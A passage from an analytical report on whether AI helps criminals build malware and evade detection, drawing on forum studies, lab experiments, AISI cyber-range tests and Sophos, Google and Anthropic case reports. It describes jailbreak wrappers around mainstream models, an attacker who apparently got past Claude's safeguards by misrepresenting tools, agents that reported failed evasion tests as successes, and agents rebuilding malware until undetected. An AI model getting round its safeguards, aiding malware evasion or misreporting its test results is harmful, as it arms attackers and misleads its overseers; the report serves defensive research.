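But they counted words, so a post that ridicules ChatGPT counts the same as one from a person who depends on it, and somebody who uses a chatbot to write a letter to a bank has no need to say so. The nine communities also deal mainly in hacking, stolen cards, forged documents and laundering, so the search spam and romance scams where Hughes and colleagues found AI was used most successfully are largely missing. Even in the hacking community, only about 1% of posts and comments mentioned AI, and threads that began with a post about it drew no more replies than other threads.

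### WormGPT and its imitators

Much of the early alarm about AI and malware concerned chatbots that criminals sold to each other. The best known, WormGPT, went on sale in June 2023. Its developers advertised it with posters and sample answers, and said they had built it on GPT-J, a small model that anyone could download. They closed it that August, complaining about media attention. In their farewell message, they described WormGPT as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known trick for bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards.

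Sophos found nine similar products in 2023. One, XXXGPT, cost $90 a month, and a user who tried the demo could not get it to write malware. Evil-GPT cost $10, and Sophos thought it would appeal to people who wanted a "cool toy". A year later Sophos found only three new ones. The first had a broken link, the second was unfinished, and a user dismissed the third as no different from normal ChatGPT.

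In the first seven months of 2025, about two years after the original WormGPT closed, its name still accounted for 26% of the mentions of criminal AI products that Dupont and his co-authors found. FraudGPT had 18% and DarkGPT 16%. According to Help Net Security, many of these products were wrappers, which pass a customer's request to a mainstream model along with text meant to get round its safeguards. Buyers complained about quality and worried that the sellers were recording what they typed. Some people had stopped paying altogether. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users showed newcomers how to build their own replacements for WormGPT.

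Hughes and colleagues saw a lot of excitement about such products, many requests for free access, and no significant evidence that anyone had used one to learn hacking or build a working tool. Discussion of the products has declined since early 2024.

AI may still be useful to criminals even though these products failed. Most were poor substitutes for models that criminals could also use directly. An experienced programmer can ask an ordinary chatbot why a program crashes, and it has no reason to refuse. If most of the useful help is of this kind, the market for criminal chatbots would stay small even if many criminals used AI every day.

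### What changed in 2026

AI coding tools improved greatly around the end of 2025, so Hughes and colleagues analysed 575 more threads in a second sample running to July 10, 2026. They report that from January many forum members adopted Claude for vibe coding, much as ordinary software companies did. Most used it for general programming to support a criminal business. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. People who had finished a project complained more often than before about technical debt, the growing effort needed to maintain hastily written code that nobody fully understands.

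It is harder to say how widespread the change was, because an AI model looking for threads about vibe coding selected 548 of the 575. The remaining 27 came solely from the other two samples. The researchers had warned in the first part of the study that threads chosen this way, taken alone, gave a "wholly misleading" picture of forum activity. A separate keyword count shows mentions of Claude rising rapidly in early 2026, so the growth in interest was probably real. But the 575 threads cannot show how vibe coding compares with everything else forum members do.

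Since January, forum users have repeatedly announced that they had completed a program with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software work. If writing code had been what held these people back, AI should have brought at least some of them more income. They seem to have lacked customers instead. This fits the view that code was never scarce, though the evidence is indirect because many of the projects were not malware.

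Sophos quotes forum users who fear that AI will reduce the work available to people who write malware and scripts for others. These users know their market and have no obvious reason to invent the worry. But they were predicting a loss of work, and Sophos gives no figures for their orders or fees. If Conti's payroll is typical, a large gang would also gain little from cheaper programmers.

Sophos also collected adverts from March and April 2026 for tools that supposedly used AI, but did not check the sellers' claims. One seller, previously known mainly for building websites and control panels, offered a model that could write and debug several kinds of malware. Another advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike that connected to Claude. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for testing a company's defences, and criminals often misuse it. Sophos thought the connection to Claude mainly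 added convenience. A third advert, unrelated to writing malware, was for a marketplace where software would pick out the parts of stolen company files worth selling.

### How much does silence prove?

Criminals who have found a good use for AI may not mention it. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and they acknowledge that open forums miss closed groups, larger gangs and people who have moved to services such as Discord and Telegram. But they argue that real gains would have produced a visible secondary market, with people selling AI-based tools, adapting them for customers or writing guides to them. An earlier generation made money in the same way, by helping people run programs that were hard to use. AI is also a fashionable selling point, so sellers whose products had really improved because of it would want to say so.

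The reply is stronger because members of the same forums do discuss AI at length where it works, and they traded advice on search spam and bots in some detail. But threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then steadily declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that people stopped discussing the methods because they had started to work. If success can also end discussion, a lack of discussion is hard to interpret. The two arguments are consistent only if members discuss successful methods heavily before they stop, as they did with article writing. For malware evasion, Hughes and colleagues found heated arguments but no early period of people reporting that it worked.

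Criminals also have more reason to keep quiet about evasion than about almost anything else. Explaining a spam method attracts competitors, but a malware author who explains a new disguise may find it useless within days, because security companies read the forums too. Pride may also keep skilled programmers from admitting that they used AI on their malware. In 2025 Sophos described a prominent user publicly accusing another of passing off useless ChatGPT code as his own malware. On the more technical forums in 2026, many users still regarded AI-written code as a violation of their craft.

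He could still sell the result. Crypter sellers have advertised openly for years without revealing how their disguises work, and one who used AI to produce better disguises could do the same. The lack of such adverts in the open forums up to the end of 2025 is therefore evidence against AI having greatly improved evasion, at least among people who sell to the public. It is much weaker evidence about gangs with their own testers, like Conti, which had no need to advertise. Sophos and Dupont's group both looked at forums with more professional members, but even there people are talking to strangers and may hold back.

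A secondary market of some kind began to appear in 2026. From January, Sophos saw more offers to hire or work with specialists who could use AI for other people, and Hughes and colleagues report strong demand for AI "skills". Neither says that the customers wanted help with malware, but by the standard Hughes and colleagues set, these adverts are a reason to keep looking.

Dupont suggests measuring the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI, but concedes that "advertising does not mean adoption". Sellers exaggerate, so the share could rise long before any product improved. Prices would be harder to fake. If AI had made disguising malware much easier, competition among crypter sellers should have lowered their prices or made each disguise last longer for the same money. Hughes and colleagues make a similar suggestion about the price of services that sell fake nude images,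 where a high price may mean that safeguards are working. Neither Sophos nor Hughes and colleagues tracked crypter prices.

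## What do controlled tests show about pieces, whole programs and complete attacks?

Controlled tests are better evidence of what AI models can do than forum posts, which show only what criminals are willing to say about AI. Researchers have asked models to write single components and whole malicious programs and, more recently, to carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks. Most of the experiments on components and programs used models from 2023 or earlier. Today's models would almost certainly do much better, so the success rates are out of date, but the experiments still show which parts of the work a human had to do.

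### Single components

*GPThreats-3*, a 2023 paper by Botacin, tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, on ten tasks that malware commonly performs. None of the tasks needed more than 37 lines of code, and Botacin asked for each one 100 times. An attempt succeeded if the code compiled into a program and the program behaved as intended in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software. Depending on the task, 60% to 99% of attempts compiled, but only 10% to 90% worked. For one task, 99% compiled and 20% worked.

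Compiling is therefore a poor measure of success, though it is easy to automate. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) used it to test nine of the chatbots that criminals were selling to each other in 2023. They also paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT but never received access. They took 31 requests from the sellers' own adverts, some for malware and some for deceptive emails or websites, and sent each one to every chatbot three times. On the malware requests, the share of responses containing code that compiled ranged from 5% for XXXGPT to 67%. Evil-GPT, which was much cheaper than XXXGPT, scored 57%.

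Most of the code that compiled also got past the scanners on VirusTotal, and Lin and colleagues describe the best services' output as "high-quality malicious code". Harmless programs usually go undetected too, but when two security specialists examined 30 of the undetected samples, they found malicious functions in 26 and judged four harmless. Harmless code therefore explains only a small part of the result. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their main measures do not capture how effective the code would be.

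The researchers did test whether exploits worked. The nine services produced 50 exploits for two known flaws in the same software, and the researchers ran the 22 that compiled against a working copy of it. None succeeded, and eight only printed a description of the flaw. However, seven of 39 compiled exploits worked on a training platform of deliberately vulnerable programs. The services could sometimes reproduce a general kind of attack, but they could not fit it to a particular target, as an attacker would need to.

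In *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), the security company Netskope had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 write a component that malware uses to evade detection. The component checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use to study suspicious programs. Netskope scored 20 scripts from each model in each of three environments. A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer.

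| Environment | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine on a desktop computer | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Virtual machine in the cloud | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Physical computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The high scores on the physical computer mean little, because a script that always answered "no" would have passed every time. On the cloud machine, where the older models nearly always failed, GPT-5 passed 18 times out of 20. Netskope calls that result preliminary, and it covers only one component. GPT-5 was also harder to misuse: in response to a different request, it wrote a safer program that did not do what Netskope had asked.

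Netskope was interested in malware that would request new code from a model while running on a victim's computer. Nobody would be there to repair a faulty script, so a success rate of one in two would be a serious weakness. The same rate is a smaller problem for someone writing malware on their own computer, who would need to ask about twice to get a working script.

### Whole programs

Botacin also asked GPT-3 for malware without saying what it should do. The model tended to write about malware instead of producing any, and when he insisted on code, he got fragments that did very little. It did better when he described several components and asked for one program containing them all, but he never got more than five to work together this way.

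Botacin still obtained a working program with all ten components in 67 seconds. He designed the program in advance and integrated the components with a script that requested each one from GPT-3, corrected the model's usual mistakes, tested the result and put it in place. He suggests that skilled criminals could build a system like this for less skilled ones, as a new cybercrime-as-a-service product.

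In *An Attacker's Dream?*, Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues (2023) set out to build seven malware programs and two attack tools, the longest about 400 lines. In May 2023 they tried ChatGPT, with up to five attempts per program, another OpenAI model, and Auto-GPT, an early agent that divided a goal into smaller tasks and tested its own code. Auto-GPT produced code for none of the nine when told only what kind of program to write, but for all nine when given a list of functions. ChatGPT had helped write those lists, so deciding what a program should do was probably less of an obstacle than these results suggest.

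At this stage the researchers had only counted whether they received code. Almost all of it then needed debugging, which they did themselves with help from ChatGPT. They spent an average of 42 minutes on each of ChatGPT's programs, 30 on Auto-GPT's and 25 on the other model's. These times can't be used to rank the models, because the same people debugged the programs in that order and got better with practice. No program took more than 90 minutes, and one worked immediately.

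Pa Pa and colleagues needed only ninety minutes, but they were security researchers. They did not test beginners, who on the forums often got stuck at this stage. Their experiment shows that people with expertise could get working malware from the models of 2023 in an afternoon. It does not show how much time the models saved, because they did not time themselves writing the same programs without AI.

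### Detection in the laboratory

Pa Pa and colleagues checked the finished programs with VirusTotal, five antivirus products and one endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. On average, 13% of VirusTotal's scanners flagged a program. The five antivirus products had detection rates between 22% and 29%, depending on which model wrote the code. The EDR product detected nothing.

The low antivirus detection rates are not surprising, since the programs were new and no security company could have had a signature for them. The EDR result is more worrying because EDR is supposed to recognise what a program does. But it comes from a single product, and Pa Pa and colleagues did not track how soon security companies would start detecting the programs.

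The researchers then asked the models to disguise the programs, but this mostly made them easier to detect. The share of VirusTotal's scanners that detected each of ChatGPT's programs ranged from 4% to 26% before the disguise and from 9% to 30% after it. The models had used simple disguises that security companies already knew, and scanners could recognise the disguise itself. Auto-GPT produced two disguised programs with lower detection rates, but each rate fell by only two percentage points.

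Botacin had more success with disguising malware, after a lot of manual work teaching GPT-3 how to rework three malicious programs whose code had leaked. Out of 70 scanners, the number that detected each program fell from 52 to 43, from 38 to 35 and from 27 to 24. Most of the scanners that detected the originals still detected the new versions.

Writing new code seems to have worked better than disguising old code. Botacin used GPT-3 to generate 4,820 working variants of his own program, and some of them triggered only a few of VirusTotal's scanners. He submitted the variants gradually over 14 days. The scanners caught more of the later ones because antivirus companies had updated their products by then, even though no criminal had used the code against anyone.

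### Complete attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses capture-the-flag tasks as one of its two kinds of cyber test. Each task tests a particular skill by having a model find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

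The second kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

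In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

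The increase from three to six is weak evidence of progress, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if both versions were equally good. "Cooling Tower" gives some more reason to think the newer version is better, because the older one had got stuck there. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than an early one, and says that people had been comparing test results without realising that there were two versions.

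AISI says that neither range has active defenders or defensive software, and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attacks also start with the attacker inside the network. The ranges therefore test whether a model can make many steps work together, but not whether it can break in or evade detection. Because these steps make up an intrusion rather than a single program, the test is closer to deployment than to integration in the strict sense. "The Last Ones" ends when the attacker controls the network, before any ransom demand.

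AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but that its performance against well-defended networks is not yet known. AISI was planning new test ranges with monitoring, endpoint detection and people responding to attacks as they happen.

Still, an undefended range may resemble the companies with lax security that most ransomware criminals can choose to attack. For these attackers, the lack of defenders matters less than the test's starting point inside the network. They would normally have to buy or find that access themselves.

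### Why success on the pieces does not predict the whole

If an attack has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and no step affects another, then the chance that all of them succeed at the first try is

$$P = p^n$$

If a model has a 90% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps, it has about a 3% chance of completing all of them.

But this formula also predicts failure in experiments where models succeeded. If Mythos Preview had succeeded at each of the 32 steps as often as it did at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, 73% of the time, it would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts, but it finished three times in ten. Many of the steps were presumably easier than the expert tasks, and the model could also detect a failure and try again.

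If the ten components succeed independently at the rates Botacin reports, a single try at each would produce a complete working set about once in 275,000 times. Keeping the components that work and retrying only the ones that fail would take about 44 tries in total. Botacin's script did this checking and retrying automatically. Without some way to do this, the same model would have been nearly useless for building the whole program.

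Components that work individually may not work together, and testing them separately cannot reveal whether they do. When Botacin asked GPT-3 for several components at once, they were often incompatible because one function needed its input in a different form from the one another supplied.

Retrying is more useful when a failure does little harm. A malware author whose program crashes on his own machine loses a few minutes, but an intruder who makes a mistake in a monitored network may lose everything he has gained there. If an attack involves 32 failed tries, and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.95³², or about 19%. AISI's range did not include this risk, so its results are likely to overstate what a model could do in a monitored network.

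Laboratory tests are more realistic for integration, because criminals also assemble and debug their programs in private. In the 2023 experiments, people mainly contributed by checking what had gone wrong and getting it fixed. An agent that runs and tests its own code can take over some of that work. Auto-GPT already attempted this in 2023, but its programs still needed half an hour of human debugging on average.

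### People with and without AI

None of these experiments compared people with and without AI, so none measures uplift. AISI tested models working alone, and its figure for humans is an estimate of how long they would need. In the tests by Botacin and by Pa Pa and colleagues, experts used the models.

A search found no trials from 2025 or 2026 that made this comparison for malware. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) came closest. It is a case study of an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent system on capture-the-flag tasks and tried to approach performance benchmarks from a national cybersecurity competition. With one participant and no comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the student's talent and effort.

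Researchers have run more controlled tests in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One of these trials compared teams using AI and the web with teams using only the web, and found no significant difference. In a study of 57 novices doing tasks on a computer, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, AI made no significant difference to the main outcome but gave a modest benefit on intermediate steps.

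The studies used different tasks and models, so the contrast between the last two could have several causes. But we would expect such a contrast if people who get help with single steps often still fail to complete the whole task. Malware may be different, because a novice programmer can run the code, paste the error message into a chatbot and try again within a minute, while a failed biology experiment may take days to repeat and leave no clear error message.

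*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. That concern is reasonable here, given the beginners on the forums who would have done better with ready-made scripts than with AI.

Researchers could test integration without anyone making malware. They could give novices the separate parts of a harmless program, such as one that backs up files and lets a technician control a computer remotely, and deliberately leave faults in those parts. Some participants would have only a search engine, and the rest would also have AI. The researchers would measure how many people got the program working and how long they took. They would learn little about evasion, since ordinary software isn't designed to avoid detection, and the trial would leave out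 the option of buying finished malware from a criminal.

### From the laboratory to criminal use

A criminal will use a model only if it suits him better than the alternatives. In May 2023, someone with the skills of Pa Pa and colleagues could have used one to make new ransomware with an hour or so of debugging. He could also have joined a ransomware service and used its tested program. The experiment shows that making ransomware with a model was possible, but not that anyone had a reason to choose that over joining a service.

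Experimenters also have an easier job than criminals in some ways. They need a program to work in their own test environment, while a criminal needs it to work on hundreds of computers he has never seen. Pa Pa and colleagues point out that their experiment left out the servers, negotiation and payment arrangements that a ransomware attack needs, although they think AI could help with those too.

Laboratory tests can also make models look less useful to criminals than they are. Researchers stop after a fixed number of attempts or when the budget runs out, but a criminal who expects a large ransom can keep going. AISI allowed 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, for each attempt at its range. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

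## Does AI help malware escape detection?

The laboratory experiments of 2023 gave little evidence that a model could disguise finished malware well. But AI could help with evasion in other ways. A model could run the cycle of testing and disguising that kept Conti's staff busy, or the malware could contact a model while running on a victim's machine and receive code that no security company has seen.

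The evidence needed to show that AI helps malware escape detection depends on how the AI is used. If it disguises an existing program, the new version has to get past security products that would have caught the original. If it automates the cycle of producing new versions, it has to keep producing them faster or more cheaply than people could. If the malware calls a model for new code while running, that code has to hide the malware better than code its author could have prepared in advance.

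### Disguising one program

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that attackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of AI-written decoy code, which does nothing harmful and seems intended to make the program look ordinary. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times.

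The attackers carelessly left in CANFAIL the model's comments marking certain blocks of code as unused, which helped Google's analysts work out what the blocks were for. Antivirus software might still have missed the program, but Google does not report how many products detected either family, or how many would have detected it without the decoy code. The two cases therefore show that real attackers thought the disguise was worth trying, but not that it worked.

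Decoy code would also do little against endpoint detection and response (EDR), because the harmful part of the program still has to run. Google lists four malware families that use AI for some kind of disguise and describes such work as "often experimental".

### An evasion laboratory

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published in June 2026, describes a more ambitious project. The company noticed an unfamiliar computer, registered under a customer's account, on which its security product was raising alerts about files in a folder called "test". Somebody was using the computer to build attack tools, and Sophos linked the work to known ransomware and data theft operations.

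The attacker had set up one virtual machine running Sophos's EDR product, another running CrowdStrike's, and a third with no EDR. The tools were also meant to get past Microsoft's Windows Defender, though Sophos does not describe a separate machine for it. By comparing results with the unprotected machine, the attacker could tell whether security software had stopped a program or the program didn't work. This setup could therefore help the attacker assemble malware as well as evade detection.

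In a case described by Sophos, an attacker used several AI agents to develop and test malware tools. One agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, handled the core operations and set rules for the others. Another tested the tools against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, and the rest did supporting jobs such as writing documentation and setting up virtual machines. Claude has safeguards against malware development, and Sophos thinks the attacker probably got round them by misrepresenting what the tools were for. The work produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 evasion techniques.

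The AI was less inventive than one might infer from those numbers. The agents had instructions to try techniques from articles that security researchers had published. According to Sophos, "humans drove the workflow". The attacker defined the agents' roles, and people reviewed the results and revised the tools, while the AI mainly coordinated the work and supported the experiments. Another of the attacker's tools, which explored a victim's network, chose each step from a fixed list, though it looked as if a model was directing it. Ordinary software has been able to choose steps this way for decades.

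The agents initially reported that most modules failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that almost all the modules got past the EDR products. Sophos found that the laboratory's documented output "does not necessarily support this conclusion" and could not explain the discrepancy. Sophos did not publish its own success rate.

The claim that nearly everything got past Sophos's product has at least two ordinary explanations. An agent may have reported a failed test as a success, which coding agents sometimes do. Or a module may have run without interruption while the EDR product was already sending a record of it to the manufacturer for analysis, so a test that looked successful in the laboratory would have ended in an alert elsewhere. Sophos found the laboratory because its product raised alerts about the files, so it detected at least some of them, although those may have been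 early versions. Sophos also has a commercial reason to doubt the claim, and outsiders cannot check the output.

As the alerts show, an attacker has to run an EDR product to test malware against it, and the product may report the test. Better code does not remove this difficulty. Conti paid a middleman heavily to obtain one security product. The attacker in the Sophos case also had a working copy of a security product, and that copy exposed the whole project.

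It is unclear how much of this the attacker could have done without AI. Sophos says that AI accelerated the development and testing, but does not estimate how long the work took or would have taken without it. Sophos also concludes that such use of AI "lowers the barrier to entry" for sophisticated attacks. The case is poor evidence for that, because a person who can design a laboratory with several machines, several agents and a control is not a beginner. The barrier would fall if the attacker sold or shared the finished modules, because recipients would not need to understand how they were made.

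### Letting the agents rebuild

GTG-20006, the Russian-linked espionage group whose agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected, seems to have given AI more of the work. The agents were designed to keep rebuilding the malware until nothing detected it. The group then put the new version on disposable servers, where victims' machines would download it. Anthropic says the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions behind the workflows, but it says this in a passage about deceptive emails, so it may not apply as well to the rebuilding.

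Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. Its investigators identified more than 20 target organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The agents maintained a toolkit that included two families of Windows malware, a password stealer and tools for attacking phones.

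The attacker Sophos discovered was testing tools in a laboratory. GTG-20006's agents also monitored malware already in use. If the group learns quickly that its malware no longer evades detection, it can replace the malware before more victims' machines detect it.

Anthropic describes what the agents were designed to do, but does not report how many times they rebuilt the malware, how long a rebuild took or how often the new version went undetected. It also does not name the security products, so the group may have been evading only antivirus signatures, or EDR as well. Anthropic's general warning is about defenders who rely on "static detections alone", which suggests that signatures were its main concern.

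Anthropic claims that capable attackers can outpace new detections, but its qualifier "at least in theory" is important. Testing the claim would require knowing how long the agents took to rebuild a detected program and how long security companies took to detect the new one. Anthropic gives neither figure.

Some of the group's malware also stopped security updates on the victim's machine so that it wouldn't receive new signatures. An attacker who could always rebuild malware faster than defenders could respond would have less need to do this. This suggests that the group still expected new signatures to cause trouble, though it isn't strong evidence against the rebuilding, because a careful espionage service might use both methods.

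Anthropic could see the group's use of Claude directly, so it knew unusually well how the group developed its tools. It probably had a much poorer view of what security software did on the victims' machines. Anthropic cites a July 2026 Microsoft report for the group's method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, but it cites no outside source for the rebuilding.

### What large collections of malware show

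Two cases can't show how often AI-assisted malware escapes detection, but two security companies have studied larger collections, with results that seem to conflict. Arctic Wolf examined 22,331 files that appeared to involve AI and found that signature-based antivirus products had missed 39% of them. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, started with 405 samples. Only 12 had reached Palo Alto Networks customers' machines, and the company's products detected all 12.

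| | Arctic Wolf | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| How it chose the files | Signs of AI in the code, such as emoji, long explanatory comments or calls to a model | Any role for AI in the malware, its delivery or its branding |
| Period | February 2025 to February 2026 | December 2024 to June 2025 for customers' machines |
| What it measured | Whether signature-based antivirus flagged a file when Arctic Wolf collected it | Whether a known file appeared on customers' machines and caused an alert |
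| Comparison with malware made without AI | None reported | None reported |

The 39% comes to about 8,700 files, and Arctic Wolf interprets it as a sign that much of this malware is structurally new. That may be right, but new malware often escapes signatures whoever writes it. Isolating AI's effect requires knowing how often antivirus products miss equally new files of the same type that people wrote without AI. If they miss 35% of those, AI accounts for at most about four percentage points, whereas a 10% miss rate would leave a large difference to explain.

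Some of the files may also have gone undetected because they did nothing. Arctic Wolf found samples that crashed before doing any harm because they tried to load a nonexistent code library. It calls these a small subset, but it manually analysed only 92 files, all scripts. Arctic Wolf gathered its collection by searching malware repositories for emoji and chatty comments, so the collection could also contain some harmless programs, and Arctic Wolf does not say how it excluded them.

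The search rules also affect the result because roughly four in ten matches came from two rules that looked for emoji in code. An experienced malware author would probably delete the emoji, comments and other leftovers, or keep the model from producing them, and the file would then not match those rules. Arctic Wolf could link only about 300 of its samples (1.4%) to targeted attacks or known groups. So the collection is probably better evidence about careless authors than about people like the attacker Sophos discovered.

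Still, Arctic Wolf found that Turkish-speaking malware authors had used AI to build tools that test, one module at a time, whether malware can get past antivirus software. It also saw signs of both AI-written code and deliberate human refinement in NyxStealer, a password stealer that criminals sell as a service and that went through six generations. Arctic Wolf believes experienced groups use AI to change a program's appearance faster. These examples fit the pattern in the Sophos case, although Arctic Wolf does not measure the time saved.

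EDR may still stop a program that signatures miss, because it watches what the program does. Arctic Wolf tested some of its samples in a laboratory, where its own products blocked most of them before they started by using machine learning to assess each file's structure instead of looking for a known signature. When samples did run, its EDR product raised alerts at several stages.

Arctic Wolf sells these products, and it does not say how many files it tested or how many of those were among the 39%. The files that antivirus missed could, in principle, also have been the hardest for Arctic Wolf's products to catch. Still, the test is a good reason not to treat the 39% as the share of AI-assisted malware that would succeed against a well-defended company.

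Unit 42 reaches the much more reassuring conclusion that the AI component "does not evade detection" and changes only how somebody writes the code. About 97% of its samples never appeared in its customer data, and many were research projects, tests of security products or ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. One group consisted of cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

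This conclusion is too strong because Unit 42 searched for each file by its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes when anything in the file changes. If an attacker had rebuilt one of the 405 programs before using it, the search would have missed the new version. The method is therefore worst at finding the malware that an automated cycle of rebuilding would produce. The detection rate of 12 out of 12 applies only to programs that somebody had already found and listed.

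The data are also old. Unit 42 published its study in August 2026, but its records from customers' machines end in June 2025, before Anthropic released the model that ran the laboratory Sophos found. Customers of one security company are not typical targets, because ransomware groups can choose companies with weaker protection, where nobody would have recorded the attack this way.

Little of what Unit 42 found on customers' machines involved using AI for evasion. Eight of the 12 files it listed were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers think was written partly with AI. The accompanying text counts seven versions instead of eight, and Unit 42 thinks that producing seven in six days suggests help from AI. But a programmer can easily produce several versions in a day without AI, so the dates alone are weak evidence.

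The sample that reached the most customers, more than 50 organisations, was disguised as a recipe application. Its valid-looking digital certificate at first kept security software from flagging the file. The product then blocked the program because few of the customer's programs came from that publisher and the file's contents looked packed or encrypted. Criminals were using such certificates to disguise malware long before they had language models.

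Sam Rubin, an executive at the same company, Palo Alto Networks, sounds far more worried. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, he calls the effect of AI "a generational shift in cybersecurity". He was drawing on the company's internal tests of advanced models and on recent misuse of commercial AI tools, so he and the malware study could both be right about different periods. He was also speaking about attacks in general, and neither his statement nor the study measures how much AI improves malware's disguise.

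### Malware that asks for new code

Some malware contacts an AI model while it runs. In theory, every copy could then rewrite itself after reaching a victim, which would make signatures nearly useless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported the first such families the group had identified. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to rewrite itself, and one version was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its entire code every hour.

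However, PROMPTFLUX was experimental. In the samples Google examined, some features were incomplete and the author had disabled a self-modification function. Google found that the program could not compromise a victim's device or network in that state. Google also shut down the assets connected with the activity, which a model's owner can do whenever it discovers malware that depends on its service.

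The Russian state group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL in real attacks against Ukraine. The malware used a model to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, but not to disguise itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that later samples included other measures to hide the code, so the developers evidently did not think that generating commands while the malware ran was enough to avoid detection.

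Two later discoveries follow the same pattern. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that requests code from Gemini to download and start another program. Google thinks this was meant to make detection harder, but that a single developer or small group was probably still testing the idea. It had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from such experiments. By May, Google had also analysed PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. These instructions help the malware stay on the phone and operate it, but don't change its own code.

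About 8% of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection contained code for calling an AI model. Much of this use was primitive, such as choosing names or generating messages. Such code was one of Arctic Wolf's reasons for including a file, so the 8% figure can't be used to estimate how common the practice is among malware in general.

Calling a model from the victim's machine has disadvantages for an attacker. The malware has to connect to an outside service, which gives defenders something else to notice, and it often carries an access key that the provider can cancel. The model may also write faulty code, as Netskope's tests suggested, with nobody there to fix it. QUIETVAULT, another program in Google's 2025 report, avoids some of these problems by using AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, but it uses them to search for passwords and other secrets.

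An attacker can ask a model for new code beforehand, test it and send out only the versions that work. This gives most of the benefit of malware that rewrites itself, with far less that can go wrong. It may explain why the groups with the most to gain from evasion, such as GTG-20006, run their AI agents on their own machines.

### Which claim the evidence supports

The claim about testing and rebuilding has the best support. A criminal operation and an espionage group both built systems of agents to do this, and two companies discovered them independently. In both cases, AI took over some of the repetitive work that Conti had paid people to do. These cases are enough to conclude that some capable attackers use AI to reduce the work of evading detection. There is no comparable evidence that beginners can do the same, or that the resulting malware gets past EDR more often than malware that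 skilled people test by hand.

The evidence that a single AI-generated disguise helps malware escape detection is weaker, because the laboratory gains were small and nobody has published detection rates for the AI-written decoys used in Ukraine. Judging by Google's reports up to May 2026, malware that rewrites itself by calling a model is still experimental.

The forum users who doubted that AI could hide malware were mostly arguing about individual disguises, and they may well have been right about those. Their doubts are less relevant to a private laboratory where an attacker can test malware against security products. Both known systems of this kind were discovered because a company could observe them, Sophos through its security product and Anthropic through its model. An attacker who ran a model on his own hardware and tested against products that could not report back would have been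 much harder to find, so we can't tell from two cases whether such systems are rare.

AI can also make an attack easier to detect. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) describes a November 2026 report in which Google's researchers found that AI-driven tools for breaking into networks "trade stealth for velocity". They work fast but leave traces in network traffic and code. Google expects this to change as the tools improve. For now, an attacker who uses AI to get a file past antivirus software could lose that advantage by running an AI agent on the victim's network.

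A security company could measure how much the test cycle helps without releasing any malware. It could have two teams modify programs that its EDR product already detects, one using AI agents and the other only ordinary tools. It would then count how many new versions got past the product and how many days passed before the product caught them again. The attacker Sophos described ran something close to the first half of this experiment, but had no team without AI. The only success rates also came from the agents.

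## Does AI help people assemble, debug and run malware?

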